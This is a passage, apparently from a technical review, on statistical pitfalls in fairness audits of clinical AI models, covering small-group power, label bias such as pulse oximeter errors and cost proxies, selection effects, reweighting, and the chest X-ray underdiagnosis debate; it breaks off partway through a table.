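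Expected calibration error has a similar problem. Among 100 patients who all score 0.25, the observed frequency of disease will differ from 25% by about 3.5 points on average, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Among 10,000 patients the average difference is only 0.35 points, so a small group will look worse calibrated than a large one only because it has fewer patients.

### Repeated images and repeated tests

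All these formulas assume independent observations, but repeated X-rays of one patient are not independent. If each patient has m images and the correlation between results for the same patient is ρ, the effective number of images is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four images from each of 200 ill patients, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the effective number from 800 to 320. This raises the minimum detectable difference from 5 points to nearly 8.

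An assessor can account for repeated images of the same patient by keeping one image per patient or by resampling whole patients, as Lotfinia and colleagues did. Bissoto and colleagues calculated their margins of error from the number of images. Many patients in their dataset have several X-rays, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the 6 and 8 points they report.

Testing many groups also increases the risk of false alarms. In 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant gap is 64% even if the model treats every group equally. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, here to 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. It also reduces power, so detecting a 5-point gap in sensitivity takes about 1,500 ill patients per group instead of 800. This trade is uncomfortable in a safety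 check, because the stricter test protects the developer from false findings of bias but misses more real gaps. Preregistering only a few main comparisons limits the loss of power.

An algorithm can also search for groups that nobody named in advance. Bissoto and colleagues grouped X-rays by their visual features and the model's scores, then measured performance on separate X-rays so that the search could not just pick out groups that did badly by chance. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the 15 groups the algorithm found, compared with 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded characteristics. Part of that spread comes from grouping by score, because a group of patients with high scores will have high sensitivity and many false positives, whoever is in it. The group with 10% sensitivity, mostly men with a high body mass index, is more worrying, although its margin of error is 10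 percentage points.

### Intersectional groups

Dividing patients into intersectional groups, such as older Black women, leaves few patients in each group. Among 10,000 patients with 5% prevalence, 500 are ill. Splitting them by two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands gives 40 groups with an average of 12 or 13 ill patients each. Comparing one such group with everyone else would usually detect a gap only if it were nearly 30 percentage points or larger.

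Large hospital databases can also contain too few patients from some groups. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI*, used 50,650 intensive care admissions to compare two models that predict death. The study examined whether the two models' AUROCs differed within each group, rather than whether one model treated groups differently, but the loss of statistical power is similar. The data were sufficient for this comparison in 75% of the groups defined by one characteristic, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

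Standard methods can also fail in groups this small. In simulated groups of 25 patients, Adu Bonsu's test reported a difference between the models 61% of the time when there was none. A simpler case shows how such failures arise. If a model catches all 20 ill patients in a group, the usual standard error is zero, as if the sensitivity were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 84% to 100%.

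Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose the method according to group size. They count the people flagged and not flagged, inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the normal approximation. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation, which starts by assuming that all combinations of the underlying proportions are equally likely, updates that assumption with the counts, and draws many plausible values for the gap in flagging rates. Either way, they report a violation only if the 95% range for the gap excludes zero. To compare sensitivity, they apply the same method to ill patients only.

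Their method also shows when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence of disadvantage. If a model gives 90% of all people a negative result, a group needs at least 35 members before negative results for every member would be significant. An unbiased model would give all 35 a negative result 0.9³⁵ = 2.5% of the time.

In 20 random splits of the COMPAS data on reoffending, a fixed ten-point threshold flagged one small group about half the time, while the test that adjusts for group size consistently found too little evidence to flag it. In a large group in the census data, the test detected a gap that the threshold missed.

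Ferrara and colleagues present statistical significance as a replacement for a hand-picked threshold, which seems a mistake in medicine. With a million patients, a harmless gap of half a point would count as a violation, while a 20-point gap among ten ill patients would not. Someone still has to decide how large a gap matters. An equivalence test uses that decision as its tolerance margin and passes a model only if the data rule out a larger gap, so a small sample doesn't count in the model's favor.

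*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) tested how group size affects the detection of a known gap, using artificial data in which the model's sensitivity was 85% in a large reference group and 70% in some small groups. The test detected this 15-point gap, which was the same at every group size, in about 9% of runs when a small group had 5 positive cases, 52% at 30 and 95% at 120. It also flagged about 7% of the groups that had no gap. The normal approximation behind the table above predicts detection rates of roughly 11%, 43% and 95%, so sampling error is enough to explain the result.

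### What the meval toolbox computes

Free software now does much of this work. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a toolbox for medical imaging that works from a table of predictions, true diagnoses and patient characteristics, without access to the model. For each group, including intersections of groups, it calculates sensitivity, specificity, AUROC, a calibration error corrected for sample size and several other measures. It adds confidence intervals, using Wilson's method for proportions and special methods for AUROC in small groups.

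To test for a gap, the toolbox shuffles group membership many times and checks how often chance produces a difference as large, relative to its standard error, as the observed one. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni. The toolbox compares each group with people who differ on every characteristic that defines it, such as women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This keeps the number of tests manageable but leaves out young men and older women, so a gap could reflect sex, age or both.

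The user sets a minimum group size, and the toolbox highlights groups with a large gap and strong evidence for it. Both features are practical, but they draw attention away from the smallest groups. The published description includes no power calculation, so users have to work out which non-significant results are informative.

Sutariya and Petersen's own example shows why that matters. They kept one chest X-ray per patient and built a test set with up to 35 positive examples of each label from each of five racial groups. For the label "No finding", specificity differed significantly between racial groups but AUROC did not. Specificity here is the share of ill patients whom the model does not label healthy, and it is calculated from roughly 300 patients per group. AUROC also depends on the patients who had no finding, only about 35 per group, so its non-significant result is much weaker evidence.

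### Evidence for groups too small to test

The most direct remedy is to test the model on more ill patients from the small groups. Assessors can oversample these patients when measuring sensitivity, because sensitivity does not depend on how common the disease is in the test set. Positive predictive value does, so assessors would have to recalculate it for the real prevalence. Oversampling also works only if the added patients are typical, since severe cases from a specialist clinic could make the model look better than it is.

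Combining data from several hospitals or years gives larger samples, but a difference between hospitals may then be mistaken for one between groups. Partial pooling moves a small group's result toward the overall average, with smaller groups moved further. Suppose a model catches 6 of 10 ill patients in one group and 85% overall, and true sensitivities typically vary between groups by about 5 points. Partial pooling then puts the group's sensitivity at about 81%. This is a sensible estimate if the group resembles the others, but if the model really does miss far more ill patients in this group, the estimate hides most of the difference.

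*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group that is too small to test as unresolved, and reporting its raw gap, confidence interval, size and minimum detectable difference. Where there is reason to suspect harm, it recommends evidence about how the decision is made: the features the model uses, the path from a patient's group to the outcome, and documented practice. For example, Roy and colleagues cite a study in which pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A hospital with only ten ill Black patients in its test data would therefore have good reason to distrust a model that relies on oximeter readings, whatever its own comparison of the two groups showed.

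Clinicians can also review every missed case in a small group, which is impractical in a large one. They might find that the model missed several patients for the same reason, such as an implant that obscured part of the image. Such a review can identify a cause of harm but can rarely measure how much harm it does, and finding no cause is only weak evidence that the group is not being harmed.

The hospital still has to decide what to do in the meantime. Adu Bonsu lists restricting a model's use as one possible response when an audit identifies a high-priority group, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients from poorly served groups to a specialist. Restricting use also carries a risk, because it can deny a small group a model that would have helped them. It makes most sense when a specialist is available to read the image and there is a specific reason to expect the model to fail.

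## Errors in recorded diagnoses and group labels

A larger sample makes a measured gap more precise, but it doesn't correct errors in the records. Every calculation so far has assumed that the recorded diagnosis and the recorded race or sex are correct. If the reference standard is wrong more often in one group than in another (label bias), a fairness test can pass a biased model or fail a fair one. Pfohl and colleagues point out that an assessor can't detect the resulting errors from the data without knowing how the bias arose.

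### Missed diagnoses

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups have a disease. Clinicians fail to record it in 5% of them in group A and 40% in group B. In both groups, an AI model flags 90% of the recorded cases but 30% of the unrecorded ones, as might happen if clinicians and the model both miss mild or unusual cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 950 | 600 |
| Recorded cases that the model flags | 855 | 540 |
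| Unrecorded cases | 50 | 400 |
| Unrecorded cases that the model flags | 15 | 120 |
| Measured sensitivity | 855/950 = 90% | 540/600 = 90% |
| True sensitivity | 870/1,000 = 87% | 660/1,000 = 66% |

The test finds no gap in sensitivity, although the true gap is 21 points. If each group also includes 9,000 healthy people and the model flags 10% of them, the measured false positive rates are 10.1% and 10.9%, so the model passes an equalized odds test that allows a five-point gap. The only visible sign of a problem is the lower recorded rate of disease in group B (6% against 9.5%), which an assessor could easily mistake for a real difference.

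The size of the error in each group follows a simple rule:

measured sensitivity − true sensitivity = share of cases unrecorded × (share of recorded cases flagged − share of unrecorded cases flagged)

This gives 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 points in group A and 0.40 × 0.6 = 24 points in group B. If the model finds unrecorded cases as often as recorded ones, the error is zero, however many cases clinicians miss. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) proves this for records that contain missed diagnoses but no false ones. Missed diagnoses therefore distort measured sensitivity when the model tends to miss the same cases as clinicians, but not when clinicians miss cases at random.

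Missed diagnoses in the training data can also make the model itself less accurate for one group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment on medical images that relabeled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained models on the altered data and tested them on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a patient's group was harder to identify from the images (AUROC below 0.9), because the models could learn to recognize the disease from the other group's correct labels. The underdiagnosed group lost more accuracy when group membership was easier to identify.

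False diagnoses in the records can make a model appear less sensitive in one group when it isn't. Suppose a model catches 85% of ill people in both groups, but 10% of the recorded cases in one group are healthy people, and the model flags a tenth of those healthy people. Measured sensitivity in that group is 77.5%, so the model fails a fairness test that requires equal sensitivity.

In two studies of image segmentation, in which a model outlines an object or organ, label errors made the measured gap between groups too large in some cases and too small in others. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), flawed labels raised one measure of the gap between age groups from 0.080 to 0.106. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) used photographs of celebrities, among other images, and varied the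 amount of label corruption. As corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap fell from 11.4% to 10.0% while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. The test overstated the gap at 50% corruption and understated it at 75%, so an assessor can't assume that bad labels make a model look fairer.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health need

Accurate records can also mislead if they describe a proxy, an outcome that stands in for the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the models mentioned earlier that used predicted cost to choose patients for extra care. The model did not use race, and patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the extra care. The study used the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

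The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed a routine test of calibration by race, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions.

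To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase was smaller when the researchers trained actual models on better labels. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted total cost, 21.0% for one that predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic conditions.

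Doctors, who made the final decisions on enrollment, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was measured in a trial on existing data, and the paper presents the use of better health measures in a later version of the product as a goal, so the result does not show that patients have benefited.

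### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter measures blood oxygen less accurately than a blood sample does, but it doesn't require a needle in an artery. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared the two methods in patients who had both. The data included 10,789 pairs of readings from 1,609 patients at the University of Michigan and 37,308 pairs from 8,392 patients in intensive care at other hospitals.

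When the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92% to 96%, the true oxygen saturation at Michigan was below 88% in 12% of readings for Black patients and 4% for White patients. In the larger group of hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%.

A developer might build a model that warns of low oxygen and use oximeter readings as the reference standard. A model that reproduced those readings perfectly would have a sensitivity of 100% and no false positives in either group, so it would satisfy equalized odds. It would still miss the same Black patients as the oximeter.

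The usual accuracy test for oximeters can also hide the problem. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) describes the standard measure as the root mean square difference between oximeter and blood test results, pooled over all readings and participants. If this error is 2 points for the 85% of readings from lighter-skinned people and 3.5 points for the other 15%, the pooled error is only 2.3 points. Squaring the errors also removes their direction, so a falsely reassuring reading counts the same as a falsely alarming one.

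A newer study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), measured skin tone directly instead of relying on race. It tested five fingertip oximeters that England's health service had given to COVID patients, using 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. Readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for patients with lighter skin. When true oxygen saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters still showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings for darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin, depending on the device. Patients with darker skin therefore had more false negatives, and they also had fewer false positives, the same pattern as the shifted scores described earlier.

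The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found that undetected low blood oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but that the evidence is insufficient for firm conclusions about its clinical effects.

The FDA warned about the limits of oximeters in 2021, and its draft guidance of January 2025 asks manufacturers for better evidence. It recommends assessing study participants' skin tone both by eye, with a color scale, and by measurement, and labeling devices that perform comparably across skin tones (Healio, 2025). The guidance was still unfinished in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that completing it was a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year. Medtronic had already announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared an oximeter whose clinical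 studies included the full range of skin tones. But better devices don't correct the old readings in hospital records, which developers may use for years.

### Selective testing

Doctors can confirm some diseases only by ordering a test. If they order it less readily for one group, the records contain fewer confirmed cases from that group, and the missing cases are probably not typical. This happens even if every patient is in the dataset.

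Fawkes and colleagues describe the same difficulty in lending, where a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. They note that the assessor has the advantage of also seeing the model's output for people who got no loan. The same is true in medicine for untested patients.

Suppose 1,000 patients from one group come to a hospital with symptoms of a blood clot in the lung, and doctors send 600 of them for a scan.

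| | Scanned | Not scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 180, of whom 90 have a clot | 40 |
| Not flagged | 420, of whom 10 have a clot | 360 |

Measured sensitivity is 90/100 = 90%, whether the assessor leaves out the 400 patients without a scan or counts them as healthy. But nobody knows how many of those 400 had a clot. If all 360 unflagged patients among them did and none of the 40 flagged ones did, sensitivity would be 90/460, or about 20%. If only the 40 flagged patients did, it would be 130/140, or about 93%.

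That range is nearly useless, but a reasonable assumption narrows it. Doctors usually scan the patients who worry them most, so the unscanned patients may be no more likely to have a clot than scanned patients with the same model result. If so, up to 20 of the 40 flagged patients and up to about nine of the 360 others could have clots, which puts sensitivity between 83% and 92%.

The assumption fails if doctors overlook ill patients in this group, which is the kind of error fairness assessors should worry about. The hospital can check by following up a random sample of the 360 patients, and this check is most important for the group that doctors test least. If follow-up established that none of 100 sampled patients had a clot, more than nine clots among the 360 would be unlikely, and sensitivity would probably be at least 83%.

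### Errors in recorded race and ethnicity

Errors in the group label usually make a gap look smaller, because each recorded group contains some people from the other. If the errors are unrelated to the model's performance, then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of recorded group A that belongs to B − share of recorded group B that belongs to A)

Even rare errors in group labels matter when one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose a hospital has 9,000 ill patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, and records 2% of each under the wrong group. The records show 1,160 patients in group B, but 180 of them, or 16%, belong to group A. A true gap of 10 points between the groups appears as 8.4, and a true gap of 5.9 points appears as just under 5, which is within a five-point margin.

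Race may also be the wrong category. Oximeter errors depend on skin tone, and Martin and colleagues regard race and ethnicity as poor substitutes for it. Of the 903 patients in their data, 455 had brown or dark skin when measured, but only 177 were recorded as Black. Another 166 had no usable ethnicity because the hospital had not recorded it or the researchers could not link the patient to routine records. Even if all 166 were Black, at least 112 patients with brown or dark skin would not be. Comparing Black patients with everyone else would therefore put many people whose readings are prone to the same error into the comparison group.

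An assessor who drops patients with missing race assumes that the gap in sensitivity between groups is the same among them as among everyone else. To find the widest possible range for the overall gap, the assessor can assign the dropped patients whose illness the model missed to one group and those whose illness it detected to the other, then do the reverse.

Broad categories also limit which groups can be studied. Obermeyer and colleagues counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, whatever other race they also reported. They acknowledge that this makes it impossible to study people with several racial or ethnic identities.

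If the records lack race, some assessors infer it from surnames and addresses. The resulting errors are unlikely to be random. A Black patient who lives in a mostly White neighborhood is more likely to be put in the wrong group, and may also have different access to care from other Black patients. The simple formula no longer applies, and the measured gap can be too large or too small. Fawkes and colleagues leave errors in the group label out of their own analysis but point to existing methods for calculating the range of gaps consistent with such errors.

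### Sensitivity analysis

Assessors seldom know how many diagnoses are wrong, but they can calculate how many would have to be wrong to change the verdict. This is a sensitivity analysis (the name has nothing to do with a model's sensitivity). The procedure in Fawkes and colleagues has these steps:

1. Define the outcome that matters, and draw a diagram of what could make the recorded outcome differ from it, including the patient's group and characteristics.
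2. Choose a number that limits the error, such as the largest share of patients whose diagnosis might be wrong, and add any other assumptions that medical knowledge supports.
3. Calculate the smallest and largest gap consistent with the test results and those assumptions. Free software from the researchers does this by solving an optimization problem.
4. Repeat with larger errors until the range includes gaps that would reverse the verdict.

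The pneumonia model from the first section caught 83 of 100 ill women and 170 of 200 ill men, and passed with a margin of five points. Suppose the radiologists never diagnosed pneumonia in a healthy patient but missed some cases. The model's sensitivity would be highest if it flagged all the missed cases and lowest if it flagged none.

| Missed cases, up to (per 1,000 patients of each sex) | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | Gap, men minus women |
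|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 85% | 2 points |
| 4 | 79.8% to 83.7% | 83.3% to 85.3% | −0.3 to 5.5 points |
| 10 | 75.5% to 84.5% | 81.0% to 85.7% | −3.6 to 10.3 points |
| 50 | 55.3% to 88.7% | 68.0% to 88.0% | −20.7 to 32.7 points |

Four missed cases among 1,000 women are enough to turn the pass into a fail, even if all the men's diagnoses are correct. These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them.

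Fawkes and colleagues applied their method to 14 standard datasets, mostly about lending, crime, education and employment. The only clinical dataset concerns readmission of patients with diabetes. Readmission is a proxy for recurring illness. The researchers consider it a fairly reasonable one, but it may also depend on differences in the quality of care.

The study covered 18 models for each dataset, combining three types of algorithm with six fairness criteria that the models had to satisfy. Small errors in the data could make the result meaningless for every criterion except demographic parity. Equalized odds was more fragile than a criterion based on either of its error rates alone, because it takes the larger of the two gaps between groups. Equal predictive value was the most fragile overall, although the order varied between datasets. In census data about income, the equalized-odds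 gap could reach its maximum possible value when 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of the population was missing.

The result for demographic parity is not a reason to prefer it, since wrong diagnoses can't affect a measure that ignores diagnoses.

Clinical evaluations can omit an analysis of how errors in the recorded outcome affect their results, even when that outcome is plainly a proxy. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, tested a model that predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery on 397,150 patients of the US veterans' health system. They defined prolonged use as a new opioid prescription 90 to 180 days after the operation. But patients may not take what a doctor prescribes, or may get opioids elsewhere, and doctors may prescribe differently to patients in equal pain. The evaluation compared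 AUROC, calibration and clinical benefit across many groups but did not estimate how errors in the outcome could change those comparisons.

### When the bounds are too wide

An assessor arguably learns nothing from a range of −21 to 33 points. The extremes are also unlikely, because the model would have to catch every missed case in one sex and none in the other. A wide range is not evidence that the model is biased, and an assessor who rejected every model with a wide range would reject nearly all of them.

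The number of errors that would reverse the verdict is often more useful than the range. For the pneumonia model, four missed cases among women would reverse it, and a clinician can judge whether three radiologists reading 1,000 X-rays might miss that many. If it took 100, the pass would deserve much more confidence.

Further assumptions can also narrow the range. If the radiologists missed ten cases in each sex, and the model flagged the same share of those missed cases in women as in men, the gap lies between 1.2 and 5.5 points instead of between −3.6 and 10.3. If the model also flagged at least half of the missed cases in each sex, the gap is at most 3.3 points and the verdict still holds.

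An assumption can just as easily produce false confidence. Fawkes and colleagues show this with the COMPAS data on reoffending, which misses people who reoffended without getting caught. If the analysis assumes that getting caught is unrelated to the characteristics the model uses, the true and measured missed-case rates are identical at any level of error, and the problem seems to disappear. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding them one at a time to see which ones the conclusion depends on.

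Evidence about label errors is better than an assumption about them. The 2026 segmentation study describes an audit that uses only the existing labels to estimate how common errors are, how concentrated they are in one group and their direction. For the pneumonia model, the hospital could recheck diagnoses among the 663 women whom neither the radiologists nor the model classified as ill. If four of them had pneumonia, a random sample of 350 would include at least one of the four about 95% of the time. Rechecking 350 patients is a lot of work to defend one comparison, but comparing the model with the same three radiologists on thousands of new patients would not show whether the radiologists' diagnoses were correct.

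## Whether a gap comes from the model or from the patients tested

Even if the test set is very large and its diagnoses are correct, a fairness gap may come from differences between the patients in each group rather than from a fault in the model. Advanced pneumonia is easier to see on an X-ray than early pneumonia. If women come to the hospital earlier in the illness than men, a model will miss more of the women's cases, even if it gives the same score to any two patients with the same X-ray.

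### Why the best possible model can show a gap

Pfohl and colleagues studied this problem with an idealized model that always returns the true probability of disease given the information it has, so more training data could not improve it. They showed that this model will still generally perform unequally across groups that differ in health, even when the test data are representative.

Suppose a blood test sorts patients from two groups, A and B, into three categories. Within each category, both groups have the same risk of disease, but more patients in group A have high results.

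| Blood test result | Risk of disease | Group A patients (ill) | Group B patients (ill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 400 (20) | 800 (40) |
| Medium | 20% | 300 (60) | 150 (30) |
| High | 60% | 300 (180) | 50 (30) |

The model reports these risks exactly, and the hospital follows up everyone with a risk of 20% or more. This catches 240 of the 260 ill patients in group A (92%) but only 60 of the 100 in group B (60%). The false positive rates are 49% in group A and 16% in group B. Both gaps are larger than 30 percentage points, even though every patient gets the correct risk for their test result.

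Equal performance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. If a fault made the model miss another 84 ill patients in group A, sensitivity would be 60% in both groups. The model would then pass a test of equal sensitivity, even though nobody in group B would be better off.

This argument assumes that predicting accurately for every group is fair. Pfohl and colleagues consider that reasonable when patients at higher risk benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone. The assumption is less obviously right when a hospital has to ration scans.

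### Four ways groups can differ

Under covariate shift, risk factors are more common in one group than another, but a given risk factor carries the same risk in each group. The blood test is one example. Another would be a lung cancer model, if more men than women smoked and smoking were equally dangerous for both. An assessor who compared men and women with the same smoking history would find no gap.

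Under outcome shift, patients in different groups have different risks even when their recorded information is the same. Two groups might have the same blood pressure and cholesterol, but one has more heart attacks because its members can't afford their medication, a fact missing from the records. A model that doesn't use group membership will understate that group's risk. Adding group membership as an input can correct the risk estimates, but sensitivity will usually still differ between the groups.

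Under label shift, a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. If tuberculosis is more common among recent migrants but produces the same shadows on everyone's X-rays, any model that ignores group membership has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups. Its accuracy can still differ. A model with 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly classifies 86% of patients if 10% of them are ill, but only 74% if 40% are ill. For this reason, Bissoto and colleagues report how common the disease is in each group. Sutariya and Petersen found an apparent case of label shift in a skin cancer model. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups and seemed to follow how common cancer was in each, but its AUROC did not differ significantly.

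Under presentation shift, a disease is equally common in both groups but looks different in each. Eczema tends to look red on light skin and brown, purple or grey on dark skin, so a model that relies on redness will miss more cases on dark skin. Comparing only patients who have eczema does not remove this gap.

Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once.

### Patients who never enter the data

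A dataset can also misrepresent the patients a hospital will use the model on. The effect depends on how patients were selected for the dataset. If selection depends only on characteristics that the model uses, such as age, the best model for each group is still correct for the whole population. If it depends only on whether patients have the disease, the best model's risk estimates will be wrong, but patients from different groups with the same estimate will still have the same true risk. If it depends on both disease and group, the test results may be a poor guide to how the model will perform on the hospital's patients.

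In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, the dataset included 80% of the healthy people in each group, but 50% of the ill people in one group and 25% in the other. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and a true risk of 20%. The dataset then contains 100 ill and 640 healthy people from the first group, an apparent risk of 13.5%, and 50 ill and 640 healthy people from the second, an apparent risk of 7.2%. A model that learned these risks would be perfectly calibrated on the dataset. With a threshold of 10%, it would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, although their true risks are the same. An assessor would need information from outside the dataset, such as a disease register, to discover this.

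Selection may also affect MIMIC-CXR, a widely used set of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that the hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 of the 371,858 X-rays, from patients seen only in the emergency department, lack this information. The researchers did not expect selection bias, because the dataset's description listed no exclusions. But any comparison by race leaves out those emergency patients, and doctors may not admit equally ill patients of different races at the same rate.

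### A controlled comparison

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether a particular difference between patients accounts for a gap:

1. Use medical knowledge to choose a variable that might explain the gap, such as the blood test result.
2. For each patient in the whole population, estimate the probability that someone with that result belongs to the group of interest, and use it as the patient's weight.
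3. Calculate the model's performance in the whole population with these weights, which give it the same mix of results as the group.
4. Subtract this from the group's actual performance, with a confidence interval.
5. If the difference is close to zero, the variable can account for the gap. If not, something else contributes to it.

In the blood test example, the weights for group B are 800/1,200 for patients with low results, 150/450 for medium and 50/350 for high. Sensitivity in the weighted population is 60%, the same as in group B, so the test results explain the whole gap.

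Now suppose the model has a fault and flags only half of the group B patients with medium results. Group B's sensitivity falls to 45%, while that of the weighted population is 55%. The remaining ten-point gap is a sign of the fault but understates it. The fault lowered group B's sensitivity by 15 points, and it also lowered the weighted population's sensitivity because that population includes group B. An assessor could avoid this by reweighting group A alone to match group B, but Pfohl and colleagues warn that the weights can then become extreme. If only two patients in group A had low results, each would have to represent 400 patients in group B.

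*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches similar people from different groups instead of reweighting. In its comparison of men and women in census income data, the matched subset made up 19% of the test set. The sensitivity gap in that subset was 3 points, compared with 23 and 26 points in subsets chosen by two other methods. Matching gives a fairer comparison for the people it covers, but it leaves out most of the test set.

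Pfohl and colleagues tested reweighting on simulated data, where they knew how the groups differed. For each kind of difference, they trained models on 50,000 cases and tested them on 20,000. Reweighting by the information the model used removed the gaps under covariate shift, but generally not under the other shifts. Reweighting by disease status removed them only under label shift, and only if the model ignored group membership. Reweighting by the model's own score amounted to a test of equal calibration. These results match the theory, though the simulations were easy, with a single feature per person and plenty of data.

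They also used census records from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether people with low incomes had public health insurance. Recorded characteristics, such as education and working hours, explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in the income task than in the insurance task. Adding race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people from different groups with similar records had different chances of having public insurance. Nobody knows the true causes of the gaps, so these data can illustrate the method but can't confirm its explanations.

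The method can also fail to detect a bad model. Suppose a developer trains mostly on group A, where most ill patients have high blood test results, and the model learns to flag only those. Its sensitivity is 69% in group A and 30% in group B. Its sensitivity is also 30% in the whole population reweighted to match group B, so the remaining difference is zero. An assessor might attribute the gap to the patients, although a better model would have caught twice as many of the ill patients in group B. Pfohl and colleagues warn of this, since their theory mostly concerns models that fit the data as well as possible.

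One way to check whether a shared model fits a group poorly is to train a separate model for that group and see whether it does better. In the income data, separate models reduced a calibration problem in the smallest group (8,910 people), but adding race and ethnicity to the shared model did not.

Reweighting by an entire X-ray would also be useless because neural networks can recognize a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues note in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). An assessor who reweighted the population to match Black patients would give their X-rays weights close to one and everyone else's weights close to zero. This would compare Black patients with themselves, so the difference would be close to zero for any model. Age or type of disease is a better variable to reweight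 by.

### The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on three public chest X-ray datasets and on a combination of all three, with 707,626 images in total. They measured how often a model labeled a patient with a disease "no finding", using one threshold for everyone. In the Boston data, this error was more common for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher error rates.

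The models were less likely to label healthy patients in these same groups as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were selectively calling these patients healthy, because random errors would have raised both error rates. They suggested that the models had picked up and amplified existing bias in medical care. The pattern differed in data from a research hospital that selects its patients, where men and people over 80 were most often wrongly labeled healthy, although few patients were that old.

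*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) objected that the experiment could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data. The first reason was that the share of patients with no finding differed between groups. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. The paper argued that a single threshold will produce unequal error rates when groups differ this much.

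Their second reason was label bias. If doctors had missed disease more often in one group, a model that correctly detected the disease would appear to make errors. Anyone who interprets the gap as underdiagnosis must therefore assume that the test labels are mostly right. But the training labels came from the same source, so they would be mostly right too, and the model could not have learned its bias from them. This is a good objection to the explanation Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues favored, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as too few training images from some groups.

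The labels were imperfect. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and its "no finding" labels scored as low as 0.76 out of 1 when researchers compared them with radiologists' own labels. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) argues that label errors are probably not a major cause of bias, because radiologists disagreed with each other about equally often for most patient groups. This is weak evidence, since radiologists who agree may all be overlooking the same thing.

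Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, also objected that the comparison had not accounted for confounding, so another difference between the groups, such as age, could produce the gap. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both objections the same year. They had already argued in their original paper that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when a disease is more common in one group than another.

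Glocker and colleagues then tested how much of the racial gap came from the mix of patients. They trained similar models and resampled the test X-rays so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rate.

| Patients with disease wrongly labeled "no finding" | White | Asian | Black |
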